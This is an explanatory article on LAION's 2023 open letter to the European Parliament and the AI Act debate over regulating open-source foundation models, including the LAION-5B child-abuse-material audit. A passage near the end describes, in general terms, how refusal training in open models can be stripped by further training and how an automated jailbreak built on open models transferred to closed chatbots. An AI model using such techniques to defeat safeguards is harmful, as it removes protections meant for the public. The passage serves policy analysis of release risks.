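# LAION's 2023 open letter to the European Parliament on open-source AI

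## The letter and the draft law it answered

On 28 April 2023 the German non-profit LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, published an open letter to the European Parliament about open-source artificial intelligence. Parliament was then writing its version of the AI Act, a European Union law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and that entered into force in August 2024. LAION and its supporters feared that new rules for large AI models would make it impractical to develop them openly in Europe. They asked for rules that open projects could realistically follow, duties in proportion to risk, and public supercomputers. Two weeks later Parliament's committees adopted a text that exempted open-source components from the Act, but not the large models that LAION cared about most.

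### A volunteer group with a very large dataset

Volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord started LAION in 2021. Christoph Schuhmann, one of the founders, taught at a school in Hamburg. In 2022 the group released LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The dataset stores captions and links to the images, which the volunteers collected from the free web archive Common Crawl. Anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images first.

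LAION-5B's most famous use is in Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 with weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone could download. Its developers trained it on parts of the dataset. Stability AI, the London start-up that launched it, paid for the computing power and had also sponsored work on LAION-5B. LAION also trained and released its own models, so the AI Act's requirements for open models and their training data could affect much of its work.

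### How general-purpose models entered the draft

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for uses it listed as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, had to pass strict checks before they reached the market. The proposal also required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or deepfake, and it placed no new duties on most other software. The main burden fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and places it on the EU market, whether paid or free.

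A large language model fits badly into this scheme. The same model can summarise a newspaper in one product and rank job applicants in another, and its developer may never hear of either. National governments, which amend EU laws through the Council of the European Union, tried to address this with rules on "general purpose AI systems". Their officials sent ministers a final text containing these rules, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted the text unanimously on 6 December, according to a later Council note with the same title (2023).

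The Council used this term for a system that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation. If such a system might be put to a high-risk use, it would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems once the Commission had adapted them in follow-up rules, which it would have 18 months to do. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse would also have to take proportionate steps to stop it. A company that runs its model as an online service can do this by closing an account, but a developer can't cut off people who have already copied its model.

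Schuhmann's theory was that the category originated with the physicist Max Tegmark. Silke Hahn reported this in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, an article for the German technology site Heise, after talking to two LAION founders. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a pause in the development of the largest AI systems. He gave a presentation at a Parliament hearing on the Act in March 2022, and Hahn credits him with both the term and the proposal to class general-purpose AI as high-risk. This is an opponent's account, and the Council names no outside source for the idea in its own history of its text.

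Parliament wrote duties for foundation models, its term for models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks. Comparing the two approaches, the Council of the European Union noted that Parliament regulated these models earlier, before anyone builds them into a product, and put the duties directly into the law, whereas the Council had left the details to the Commission. The Council's text predated GPT-4, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and Google's chatbot Bard. All three appeared while members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were negotiating, as the digital-policy think tank Open Future pointed out in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023).

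Heise and Open Future disagree about whether the earlier drafts exempted open source. Hahn wrote in Heise that the first draft exempted both research and open source, until a revision added general-purpose AI. Paul Keller, in his analysis for Open Future, found no provision on open-source development in either the Commission's or the Council's text.

Keller is right in substance. The official version of Parliament's amendments (European Parliament, 2024) sets them beside the Commission's wording. It marks the exemptions for research and for open-source components as new, and the Commission's column beside them is blank. The nearest thing in the Commission's proposal is a statement in Recital 16 that the ban on manipulative systems should not stifle legitimate research on them. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the head of an EU law that explain its purpose.) The Council of the European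 Union did exempt research, in broad terms, which may be the source of the confusion. But the Council mentioned open source only to include it, in a definition that covered a general-purpose system however the provider released it, "including as open source software". So open-source developers had no exemption when LAION wrote its letter, and were asking for a new one.

### What LAION asked for

In LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, the signatories first welcomed the EU's plans to regulate AI, writing that "we champion AI oversight" and recalling that they had publicly called for AI rules before. They worried that the draft law might treat every foundation model as high-risk. They argued that this would harm competition, Europe's independence from foreign firms, and the safety that comes from outside scrutiny.

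LAION's main request was that open-source research and development be able to "reasonably comply" with the Act. It wanted the law to distinguish closed models offered as a service, such as GPT-4, from models that developers release as open source. It used "open source" to mean releasing all the data, the training code, the code that runs the model, and the trained model itself. Many models described as open don't meet this standard because their developers publish little beyond the weights.

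The signatories asked Parliament to exempt open-source models "where appropriate", and only from rules "intended for closed-source models offered as a service". They did not ask for open models to be exempt from the entire Act, though the letter's title, which refers to protecting open-source AI, might suggest a broader request.

They objected to a "one size fits all" approach to risk, which they said could make it impossible to deploy small models, specialised models and "local" models built for accessibility. They also asked Parliament to reconsider the term "general purpose AI", which they called vague and lacking broad scientific support. They argued that nobody can tell in the abstract whether a system is general, because its capabilities and risks depend on the size and diversity of the data, the computing power available for training and use, and the intended application. Jenia Jitsev,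 LAION's scientific director, told Hahn that much existing software for image analysis and language modelling already counts as general under the draft. This is a reasonable objection to the Council's definition, which lists image and speech recognition as its first examples. It is less useful as drafting advice, because LAION named relevant factors but proposed neither thresholds nor a definition of its own.

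LAION's remaining request was for the EU to set up publicly funded supercomputing facilities large enough for European researchers to study open-source foundation models at scale. Researchers would also use them to test the "highest-risk systems", those that a broad scientific consensus had singled out, in a closed environment with strong security controls. The letter contains no figures, but Schuhmann told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 graphics processors, roughly the number that outsiders thought OpenAI had used for GPT-4, would cost about 2 billion euros. He added that Europe should be planning for 100,000 processors. The letter does not suggest a new oversight body for AI, although Hahn wrote that it did.

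### Who signed

Two organisations and 27 individuals backed LAION's letter. The organisations were ELLIS (the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems), a network of AI researchers across Europe, and the German AI Association (KI-Bundesverband), which has more than 400 member companies, though no company signed in its own name. Nearly all the individuals were academics, and 20 gave a German affiliation, including six professors at RWTH Aachen University. The best known are Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented the LSTM, a type of neural network that was for years the standard tool for processing language, and Bernhard Schölkopf, who directs a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Two worked in North America, Irina Rish in Montréal and Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Hilde Kuehne of Frankfurt also had a post at a laboratory that MIT and IBM run together.

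Several supporters were closer to LAION than their entries in the list suggest. Jitsev's entry mentions leading a lab at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre but not the post at LAION. Jitsev, Schmidt and Patrick Schramowski, a researcher in Darmstadt, co-wrote the paper that introduced LAION-5B. Sebastian Nagel was an engineer at Common Crawl, the archive that supplied LAION's links. Robin Rombach's entry does state the connection, listing Rombach as a co-developer of Stable Diffusion. Schölkopf chaired ELLIS and Jörg Bienert ran the German AI Association, so each in effect backed the letter twice. These ties are unsurprising in a defence of open models and do not weaken its arguments, but they make the list weak evidence of what European AI researchers in general thought.

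LAION put the letter online with a short summary, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). According to Hahn, LAION sent the letter to about nine of the European Parliament's 705 members.

### What Parliament adopted

The two committees in charge, for the internal market and civil liberties, adopted their report on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The text was not yet law. Straight after the vote, Dragoş Tudorache, who had steered it through Parliament with Brando Benifei, asked to send it back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, and members agreed, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

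Under Article 2(5e) of the official text, numbered P9_TA(2023)0236, the Act "shall not apply to AI components provided under free and open-source licences", unless a provider markets them as part of a system that is high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The next sentence makes the exemption unavailable to LAION: "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models as defined in Art 3." A research exemption in Article 2(5d) covers work on a system before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

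For foundation models the European Parliament wrote a separate Article 28b. Before making such a model available on the market or putting it into service, the provider had to meet a list of duties, even if it gave the model away under an open-source licence:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
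- use only datasets whose sources and possible biases it has examined;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and have independent experts help to evaluate them;
- follow standards for saving energy and resources, once these exist, and make the model's energy use measurable;
- write extensive technical documentation and usable instructions for companies that build on the model, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
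- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

The draft law also required providers of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Article 28b sets no threshold for size or computing power and has no lighter rules for small developers. It uses the word "appropriate" six times, by Open Future's count, which left developers to guess how much testing would be enough. But Parliament stopped short of what LAION had feared in one respect, stating in Recital 60g that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The recital also excludes simpler models that people cannot adapt to a wide range of tasks.

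It was much less clear whether Article 28b covered a model that volunteers simply upload. A provider had to meet the article's duties before making a model available on the market or putting it into service. But the European Parliament wrote in Recital 12b that neither the joint development of open-source components nor their upload to an open repository "should constitute a placing on the market or putting into service". Open repositories include GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish code and models. If an upload counts as neither, a developer who does nothing more never comes under Article 28b, and the article's express mention of open-source licences has very little effect.

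Recital 12a included models among the things that people share under open licences, so it is hard to argue that "components" excluded foundation models. Recital 12c stated that developers of open components should be encouraged to publish documentation but should have no obligations towards the companies that build on those components. But Article 28(2) required the provider of a foundation model to supply documentation and technical help whenever someone built the model directly into a high-risk system.

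A lawyer could reconcile some of this. Recital 12b also describes when open source becomes a commercial activity, such as when the developer charges for the component or for technical support, or runs a platform that earns money from other services. The binding definition of "making available on the market", which Parliament did not amend, covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. On this reading, the duties in Article 28b would apply to a start-up that gives a model away and sells support, but not to a volunteer group.

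Stability AI, which had an obvious commercial interest, did not trust that reading. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, the company proposed changes to the wording, arguing that only the recitals exempted models on a repository. The articles excluded foundation models from the exemption and, in the company's view, defined "putting into service" so broadly that giving a model to any professional user would count. This was the prudent view for a developer deciding whether to release a model, since recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Open Future called the text ambiguous and hoped it would be fixed in the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording of an EU law.

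## The case for lighter rules on open models

People who have an open model's files can examine the model, build on it and run it on their own machines without asking its developer. The developer therefore doesn't know who they are. For this reason, LAION and its allies argued that duties designed for a company with customers were unworkable for open models.

### What people can do with the files

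A company that offers a model only as an online service decides what outsiders may test. LAION argued that researchers and authorities who have the data, code and weights can audit a model themselves, study its inner workings and prepare countermeasures. Jitsev told Hahn that this access matters for security even if one leaves hostile states aside, and expected open research to produce models that check other models for threats.

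In July 2023 LAION published a paper with better examples, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, together with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and EleutherAI, a research lab that began as a group of volunteers. One example is Lensa, an app that turns personal photos into glamorous portraits and that produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, so a reporter could search LAION-5B and find training images that encouraged this. Closed image generators have similar biases, but outsiders can't trace them to a source. Another example is Pythia, a set of 16 language models that EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. The lab saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, which lets researchers study how models come to reproduce passages from their training data.

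Both examples depend on published training data, which has become less common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without that data, researchers can still probe an open-weight model more freely than a paid service, but they can't trace a fault to the images or texts that caused it. The transparency argument is therefore strong for open source as LAION defined it, but much weaker for most of the models that now benefit from it.

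The argument from competition applies even if only a model's weights are open. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* puts the cost of training GPT-4 at 100 million dollars. A small firm can't afford that, but it can download an open model and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular task) for a small fraction of the price. Without open models, it would have to rent access to a model from one of a few large suppliers.

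The LAION founders compared this with Linux, the free operating system, which many companies help fund because they earn money from products built on it. They told Hahn that firms could make money by hosting open models, adapting them to difficult cases and training them on customers' own data. Schuhmann thought it was an illusion to expect anyone to recoup the cost of training a foundation model, open or closed, though he left open whether this applied to the American cloud giants. If he was right, open foundation models need funders who don't expect their money back, and lighter rules alone won't produce them. The founders said taxpayers would have to pay at first.

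Openness also lets an organisation keep its data in house. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. Hahn's interviewees added that customers of American services would depend on the goodwill of companies in another jurisdiction even if the servers were in Europe. This is the strongest of the arguments because it holds for any model that people can download, regardless of who made it or how little they disclosed about its training data.

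### Duties written for a company with customers

LAION's letter points out that people who inspect or modify a released model have "no formal relationship to the original developer". It does not say which duties this would make impossible. The July paper does, going through Parliament's Article 28b point by point:

- A quality management system normally presupposes a finished product and dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither.
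- Independent experts might have to be outside specialists under contract, which is expensive, although anyone can already examine an open model for free.
- Only whoever runs the computers can measure energy use accurately, and open projects usually train on borrowed machines.
- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had no legal existence at all for nearly three years.

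Stability AI added that developers who improve an existing model may never have seen its training data, so they can't vouch for where that data came from. The company also objected to measuring compliance against the "state of the art", which in practice a few rich firms would define.

Some of these problems have fairly easy solutions. A platform such as Hugging Face could store documents for ten years, and a computing centre could report how much electricity a project used. The quality management system is harder to solve, as is any duty to assist companies that later build on the model. EleutherAI and its co-signatories pointed to two other EU laws then under negotiation, on cybersecurity and on liability for defective products. The drafts exempted non-commercial open-source software and put the obligations on the manufacturer that builds it into a product. That is a good precedent for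 ordinary components, but less clearly so for a powerful model whose dangers are present before anyone builds it into a product. Supporters of regulation start their argument with those dangers.

The signatories supported strict rules for social scoring and facial recognition, according to Hahn, but feared that chatbots, search tools and media apps would be classed as "general purpose AI" and face similar restrictions. Schölkopf wanted a calmer debate and said the essential question about a large model was how large and diverse its training set was.

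Laws define their own terms, so Jitsev's objection that "general purpose" is not a settled scientific term isn't decisive. Developers still need to know whether the category covers them, though, and Parliament's alternative, "foundation model", was not obviously better. Stability AI called its definition "vague and overbroad" because it seemed to cover content-moderation software and business forecasting tools. The July paper nonetheless recommended keeping "foundation model", with an improved definition, and dropping "general purpose". LAION signed the paper, so by then it no longer objected to having a category, only to its wording.

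### From open letter to legal text

Stability AI had a commercial stake in open models and, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, had funded the development of LAION-5B. Its amendments, which it labelled as a discussion draft, would have had regulators ask three questions about a model:

1. Is it versatile and capable enough to regulate? An authority would set the criteria, and narrow models, such as those for weather, would drop out.
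2. Has the developer placed it on the market or put it into service? Free sharing would count as marketing only in the course of a commercial activity. It would count as putting into service only if the developer meant the model for a high-risk system.
3. Is the model used in a high-risk system, or intended for one? Only then would Article 28b apply. For other models on the market, developers would have to make their "best efforts" to follow general principles such as human oversight, robustness and privacy.

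Stability AI also wanted to shift the duty over documentation from the model's developer to the company building a high-risk system. That company would have to obtain what it needed from the developer before release, and the developer would not have to offer support. Regulators could infer a developer's intentions from its public statements, contracts and financial interests, so a disclaimer alone would not be enough to establish them.

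This scheme is coherent, but it would protect far more than hobbyists. A start-up that releases a large model as part of its business would reach the third question and then be exempt from Article 28b, as long as it did not aim the model at high-risk uses. The amended article also doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. On a plain reading, OpenAI could have sold general-purpose access to GPT-4 under the same exemption, although LAION had asked Parliament to treat that kind of service differently.

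The July paper was more moderate. GitHub had been lobbying on the Act since 2021, and its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, had urged policymakers in Brussels to exempt developers, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. GitHub and its five allies now accepted some duties for foundation models. They asked the negotiators to define "AI components", a term Parliament had left undefined, and to state that developing these components collaboratively and uploading them does not make developers subject to the Act. They supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office, a central body to coordinate enforcement, and wanted it to consult open-source developers. They also wanted the research exemption to allow limited testing in real-world conditions, because public demos are a common way to find a model's weaknesses.

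Their fifth proposal would split the requirements in Article 28b into two levels. Every foundation model on the market or in service would need risk assessment, data governance and technical documentation, and generative models would keep their additional duties. The other requirements, including the quality management system and registration, would apply only to models that developers deploy commercially or that exceed a threshold set by the AI Office. Open Future, in a statement with the same title (2023), stressed that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models.

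That is true, but the concession is smaller than it looks. If models count as components, even the basic duties don't apply to a volunteer group that only uploads one. The basic level also includes the provision on independent experts that the paper criticises as too costly. Still, of all the proposals from the open-source side, this one was the most useful to legislators, because it separated the duties that fit open development from those that don't and offered a way to treat very large models more strictly than small ones.

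LAION went further in its second open letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which called for rules that clearly favour open-source models over closed ones. LAION presented the letter on 21 September in *TOWARDS A TRANSPARENT AI FUTURE* (2023). The letter adds to the April arguments that other scientists can repeat experiments on open models and check the results, and that sharing a trained model saves the energy rivals would spend on training near-copies. It also proposes incentives for companies to release their basic models while keeping the rights to specialised versions. LAION argues that many developers have a moral duty to release their basic models because they train on public data.

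The supporters now included the nine-member board of ELLIS, David Ha of the start-up Sakana AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its own Llama models for download. The German AI Association was not among them. In July, LAION had accepted basic duties for foundation models as a compromise. Two months later it left out that compromise and wrote that regulation should focus primarily on applications rather than on open-source models themselves, which made its position that autumn unclear.

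### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION claimed in September 2023 that open models are "inherently safer" because a large community can find and fix their flaws, and it cited Linux as proof. That December, Stanford researchers reported finding links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open dataset that LAION had released in March 2022.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online harms. He said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that the work began around September 2023, after an outsider had noticed suspicious content and failed to get anyone to act.

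The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the linked images with databases of known abuse material, and used software to find other possible abuse images. They viewed none of the abuse images themselves, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media reported that the researchers found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside experts validated 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links they checked were already dead, so people who had downloaded the images earlier probably had more of this material.

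Thiel agreed with LAION on one central point, telling Hendrix that the audit was possible only because the training data was open. No outsider could have done the same audit on OpenAI's data. Thiel suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted their training data open to public audit too.

But Thiel also told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, that nobody should have released such a dataset "without a lot more rigorous attention". LAION had run filters before the release, but Thiel thought it could have removed all the known material while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. According to 404 Media, chats on LAION's Discord server show that its leaders knew of the risk in 2021. By 2022, Google had audited a LAION dataset, found pornography and racist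 slurs, and decided not to release the image generator it had trained on the dataset. The public audit came more than a year after Stable Diffusion's release, by which time the dataset and the models trained on it had spread widely.

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) said it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and invited the Stanford researchers to help improve its filters. It later complained, with some justification, that it had learned of the findings from the press one day before publication, whereas security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first.

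In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, using more than 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected child sexual abuse material from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, and said this total was an upper bound that refuted claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only material those organisations already knew about, so it can't rule out Thiel's guess that the true number was two to five times what the audit had found. LAION conceded that even the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own. It also removed links to personal photos of children found by Human Rights Watch (2024), which had identified 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset.

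The comparison with Linux fails once a flaw has been fixed. Linux users install the update and the flaw is gone, but cleaning LAION-5B did nothing to the copies on other people's disks or to the models they had already trained. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in those models. An early version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. The company Runway then removed it, but people who had downloaded it kept their copies. The removal came days after a researcher had asked why the model was still there, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

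So openness allowed outsiders to find the flaw, as LAION had promised in its letter, but it also meant that the flawed release could not be recalled. This supports checks before release, such as the duty Parliament proposed to examine the sources of training data. LAION and its allies had accepted that duty in July 2023.

### Who makes the open models

LAION also appealed to European sovereignty. It warned that if the EU inhibited open-source research, Europe would pass a "point-of-no-return" and become only a consumer of other people's AI. Open models, it argued, would let Europeans develop their own.

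For a while Europe did very well. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that European ones led after the release of ChatGPT, entirely because of two models from the French start-up Mistral AI. In January 2024 developers based 58% of their new adaptations on European models. By February 2026 the figure was 4%, and Chinese models had 70%. Total downloads by March 2026 were as follows:

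| Region | Downloads of open language models |
|---|---|
| China | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 723 million |
| Europe | 163 million |

Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounts for 942 million downloads. Downloads are a rough measure, since automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and included image and other models. For models released in the year to August 2025, they found a much narrower gap, with China at 17.1% and the United States at 15.8%. More than half the downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and international online groups. France had 1.0% and Germany 0.4%, though Germany's share is much higher when adapted models are credited to the makers of the originals.

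Scientists' choices support the same conclusion. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that each rely on a single family of language models and found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight use.

LAION could reply that Europe is better off with Chinese open models than with no open models. This is partly right, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen, and a European firm can run it without sending data to China. The firm also gives up little capability, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. But Alibaba can stop releasing new versions at any time, and a firm that has only the weights can't rebuild the model. Chinese open models therefore give Europe independence in using AI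 but not in making it, and the letter had promised both.

Regulation is a poor explanation for the decline. Europe's share peaked seven months before the AI Act entered into force, and the Act also applies to foreign developers who place models on the EU market. Fear of the coming rules may have discouraged some projects, but a lack of resources seems more important. Jitsev told Hahn in 2023 that large-scale AI research hardly took place in Europe because researchers lacked the resources for it. LAION and the German AI Association were still arguing for sovereignty in November 2025, when both signed the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* on the subject.

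The European project closest to what LAION had in mind is Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters that comes from Switzerland, outside the EU. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer and published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Apertus shows that public institutions in Europe can build a large model in the open. It is harder to tell how many people have adopted it, because Lambert and Brand count only Mistral AI and Hugging Face as European.

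## The case for regulating open models too

Zuzanna Warso of Open Future replied to LAION on 2 May, four days after the letter, in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023). Warso agreed with much of the letter. Open Future had already supported LAION's petition for a public research facility, and Warso wanted the law to protect and encourage open development. But Warso thought that some risks of foundation models "cannot be fully addressed at the application level", meaning by the companies that build products on the models, and that developers had to deal with those risks while making a model.

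Warso wanted safeguards that build on what open projects already offer, such as parts that anyone can inspect, and wanted developers, regulators and the people affected to work out the details together. Warso gave no example of a risk that only the developer can handle. Others had given several, though they were arguing with the Council and the large AI companies rather than with LAION.

### Faults that later users inherit

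In mid-April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, and several allies published a policy brief against exempting developers of general-purpose AI from the Act. The Mozilla Foundation, one of those allies, said 57 institutions and individuals supported the brief.

Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* that language models had produced hate speech and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. A company that adapts such a model for a bank or a hospital inherits these faults. It usually can't see the training data or find out what the developer failed to test. The group therefore wanted duties to begin with data collection and fall on whoever made the choices at that stage.

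The Future of Life Institute had made a similar case a year earlier in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3, and the institute warned that one such flaw could affect hundreds of products. It wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse and undergo an outside assessment before release. It expected this to save work for the many small firms that build on each model.

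The argument is strongest against closed models. Some models are open-source in LAION's full sense of the term, and a firm that downloads one can trace a fault to the training data and retrain the model. The firm still needs the money and skill to do so, which openness does not provide.

Both groups were also thinking of large companies. The Future of Life Institute described the original developers as "almost exclusively large multinational companies" from the United States or China. An October 2022 letter from ten civil society organisations, quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), likewise referred to "only a handful of providers". The AI Now brief does not discuss open source separately, as Open Future observed in *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face was among those who led the brief, and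 Hugging Face joined LAION's paper three months later, so the two camps overlapped.

In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute opposed an exemption for open source. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, proposed a definition of general-purpose AI that includes open-source software, with duties that apply whatever people later use the system for. They also wanted "know-your-customer" checks like those at banks. A provider would ask the companies using its system how they planned to use it, check regularly that they were following those plans, and withdraw their access if necessary.

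Nobody who has uploaded a model to a public repository can carry out these checks. Brakel and Uuk expected them to be easy because a large provider would probably have to check only a select number of customers. They did not explain how an open developer could comply. Read literally, their clause would have ended the open release of general-purpose models in Europe. Parliament's text contained no such clause, but the proposal shows that LAION had reason to worry about rules written for companies with customers.

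### The origin of the category

Schuhmann claims that Max Tegmark originated the category "general purpose AI". This claim is based largely on Tegmark's presentation at the Parliament hearing of 21 March 2022, and the Future of Life Institute's lobbying helps explain it.

The term predates the hearing. Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, used it when drafting the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November 2021. The draft exempted general-purpose systems from the Act. Under its new Article 52a, placing such a system on the market would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. According to Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, Tegmark was objecting to this exemption at the hearing.

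Some wording also seems to have passed the other way, from the Slovenian draft to the Future of Life Institute. The draft described systems "able to perform generally applicable functions" and listed examples, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. The definition the institute proposed in May 2022 is nearly identical.

This does not settle who used the term first. The Future of Life Institute published its first comments on the Act, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, on 4 August 2021, almost four months before the Slovenian draft. The institute could have influenced that draft, but so could the 18 member states that had sent Slovenia written comments.

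Schuhmann's claim about the push for strict rules was better supported. On 13 May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed replacing the exemption with duties. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) would have required any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems. These covered risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity. France exempted small and medium-sized firms, but not open-source software as such.

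The institute celebrated this change under the heading "France backs major FLI position" (Jones 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*) and said it had wanted it since the first draft of the Act. It had also just held a workshop for parliamentary assistants. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, also criticised the exemption at the hearing (ALLAI, *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*). Muller compared general-purpose AI to a chemical, whose maker has responsibilities even without knowing what buyers will use it for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the exemption puzzling. Tegmark was thus one of several advocates of regulating the category, and there is no good evidence that he invented it.

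### Why release changes the risk

These arguments apply whether or not a model is open. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that openness itself can add to the danger. They counted a model as open if anyone could download its weights and architecture, a looser standard than LAION's.

The case for regulating open models starts with the fact that nobody can take back a release. LAION soon faced this problem with its LAION-5B dataset. Supporters of open models value this permanence because it also means that no supplier can cut them off. The question is therefore how likely a developer is to discover something after release that would have justified withholding the model.

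Safeguards are also easier to remove from a downloaded model. Some developers put a filter around the model to block harmful output, but a user who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. Others train the model to refuse harmful requests. Undoing this takes further training, which requires some data, skill and computing power, but far less than building a model. People who misuse an open model don't have to pay for its original training. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between 1.7 and 3.4 million dollars to train, and at most 6 cents to run for a 750-word prompt.

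Open-source developers can fairly reply that closed models have weak safeguards too, since users regularly talk chatbots into breaking their rules. But a company that runs a closed model can monitor its service, close accounts and repair the weakness. Seger and colleagues also describe an automated attack that researchers developed on open models and that then worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Open weights helped expose this flaw in closed products, which is useful if researchers find it first but harmful if attackers do.

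Seger and colleagues borrowed a framework from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The criteria are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. These criteria tend to favour publication for ordinary software, because attackers often find its flaws without help and an automatic update usually removes them. Flaws in AI models are harder to locate and often have only partial fixes.

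Users of an AI model may not want the fix. A software update protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes a capability. Someone who wants an image generator to produce nudes has a reason to keep the old version. This is a better objection to LAION's comparison with Linux than the point that people are slow to update, because it applies even when a fix is free and easy to install.

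Seger and colleagues conceded that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far, and that outside researchers are most useful for studying complex safety problems. They called their judgement about attackers and defenders tentative, and thought that the models of 2023 were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They recommended withholding only "some highly capable models", at least at first, after tests that cover, among other things, what an attacker could achieve by retraining them. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages or give independently chosen auditors special access.

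These alternatives would preserve much of the outside scrutiny that LAION wanted, but they would do less for a European start-up, which needs a model it can adapt and keep. LAION had accepted in its April letter that researchers should study the "highest-risk systems" in a closed and secure environment. Its disagreement with Seger and colleagues is therefore about a small number of very capable models, and mainly about who decides, before release, which models those are.

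### Loopholes and the two-tier proposal

Gebru and colleagues warned that any easy way to avoid the rules would attract the companies that least deserve it. They were referring to the Council's clause that let a provider escape its duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions. A large developer could add such a disclaimer to its documentation and leave all the responsibility to smaller customers. Brakel and Uuk wanted to delete the clause for the same reason.

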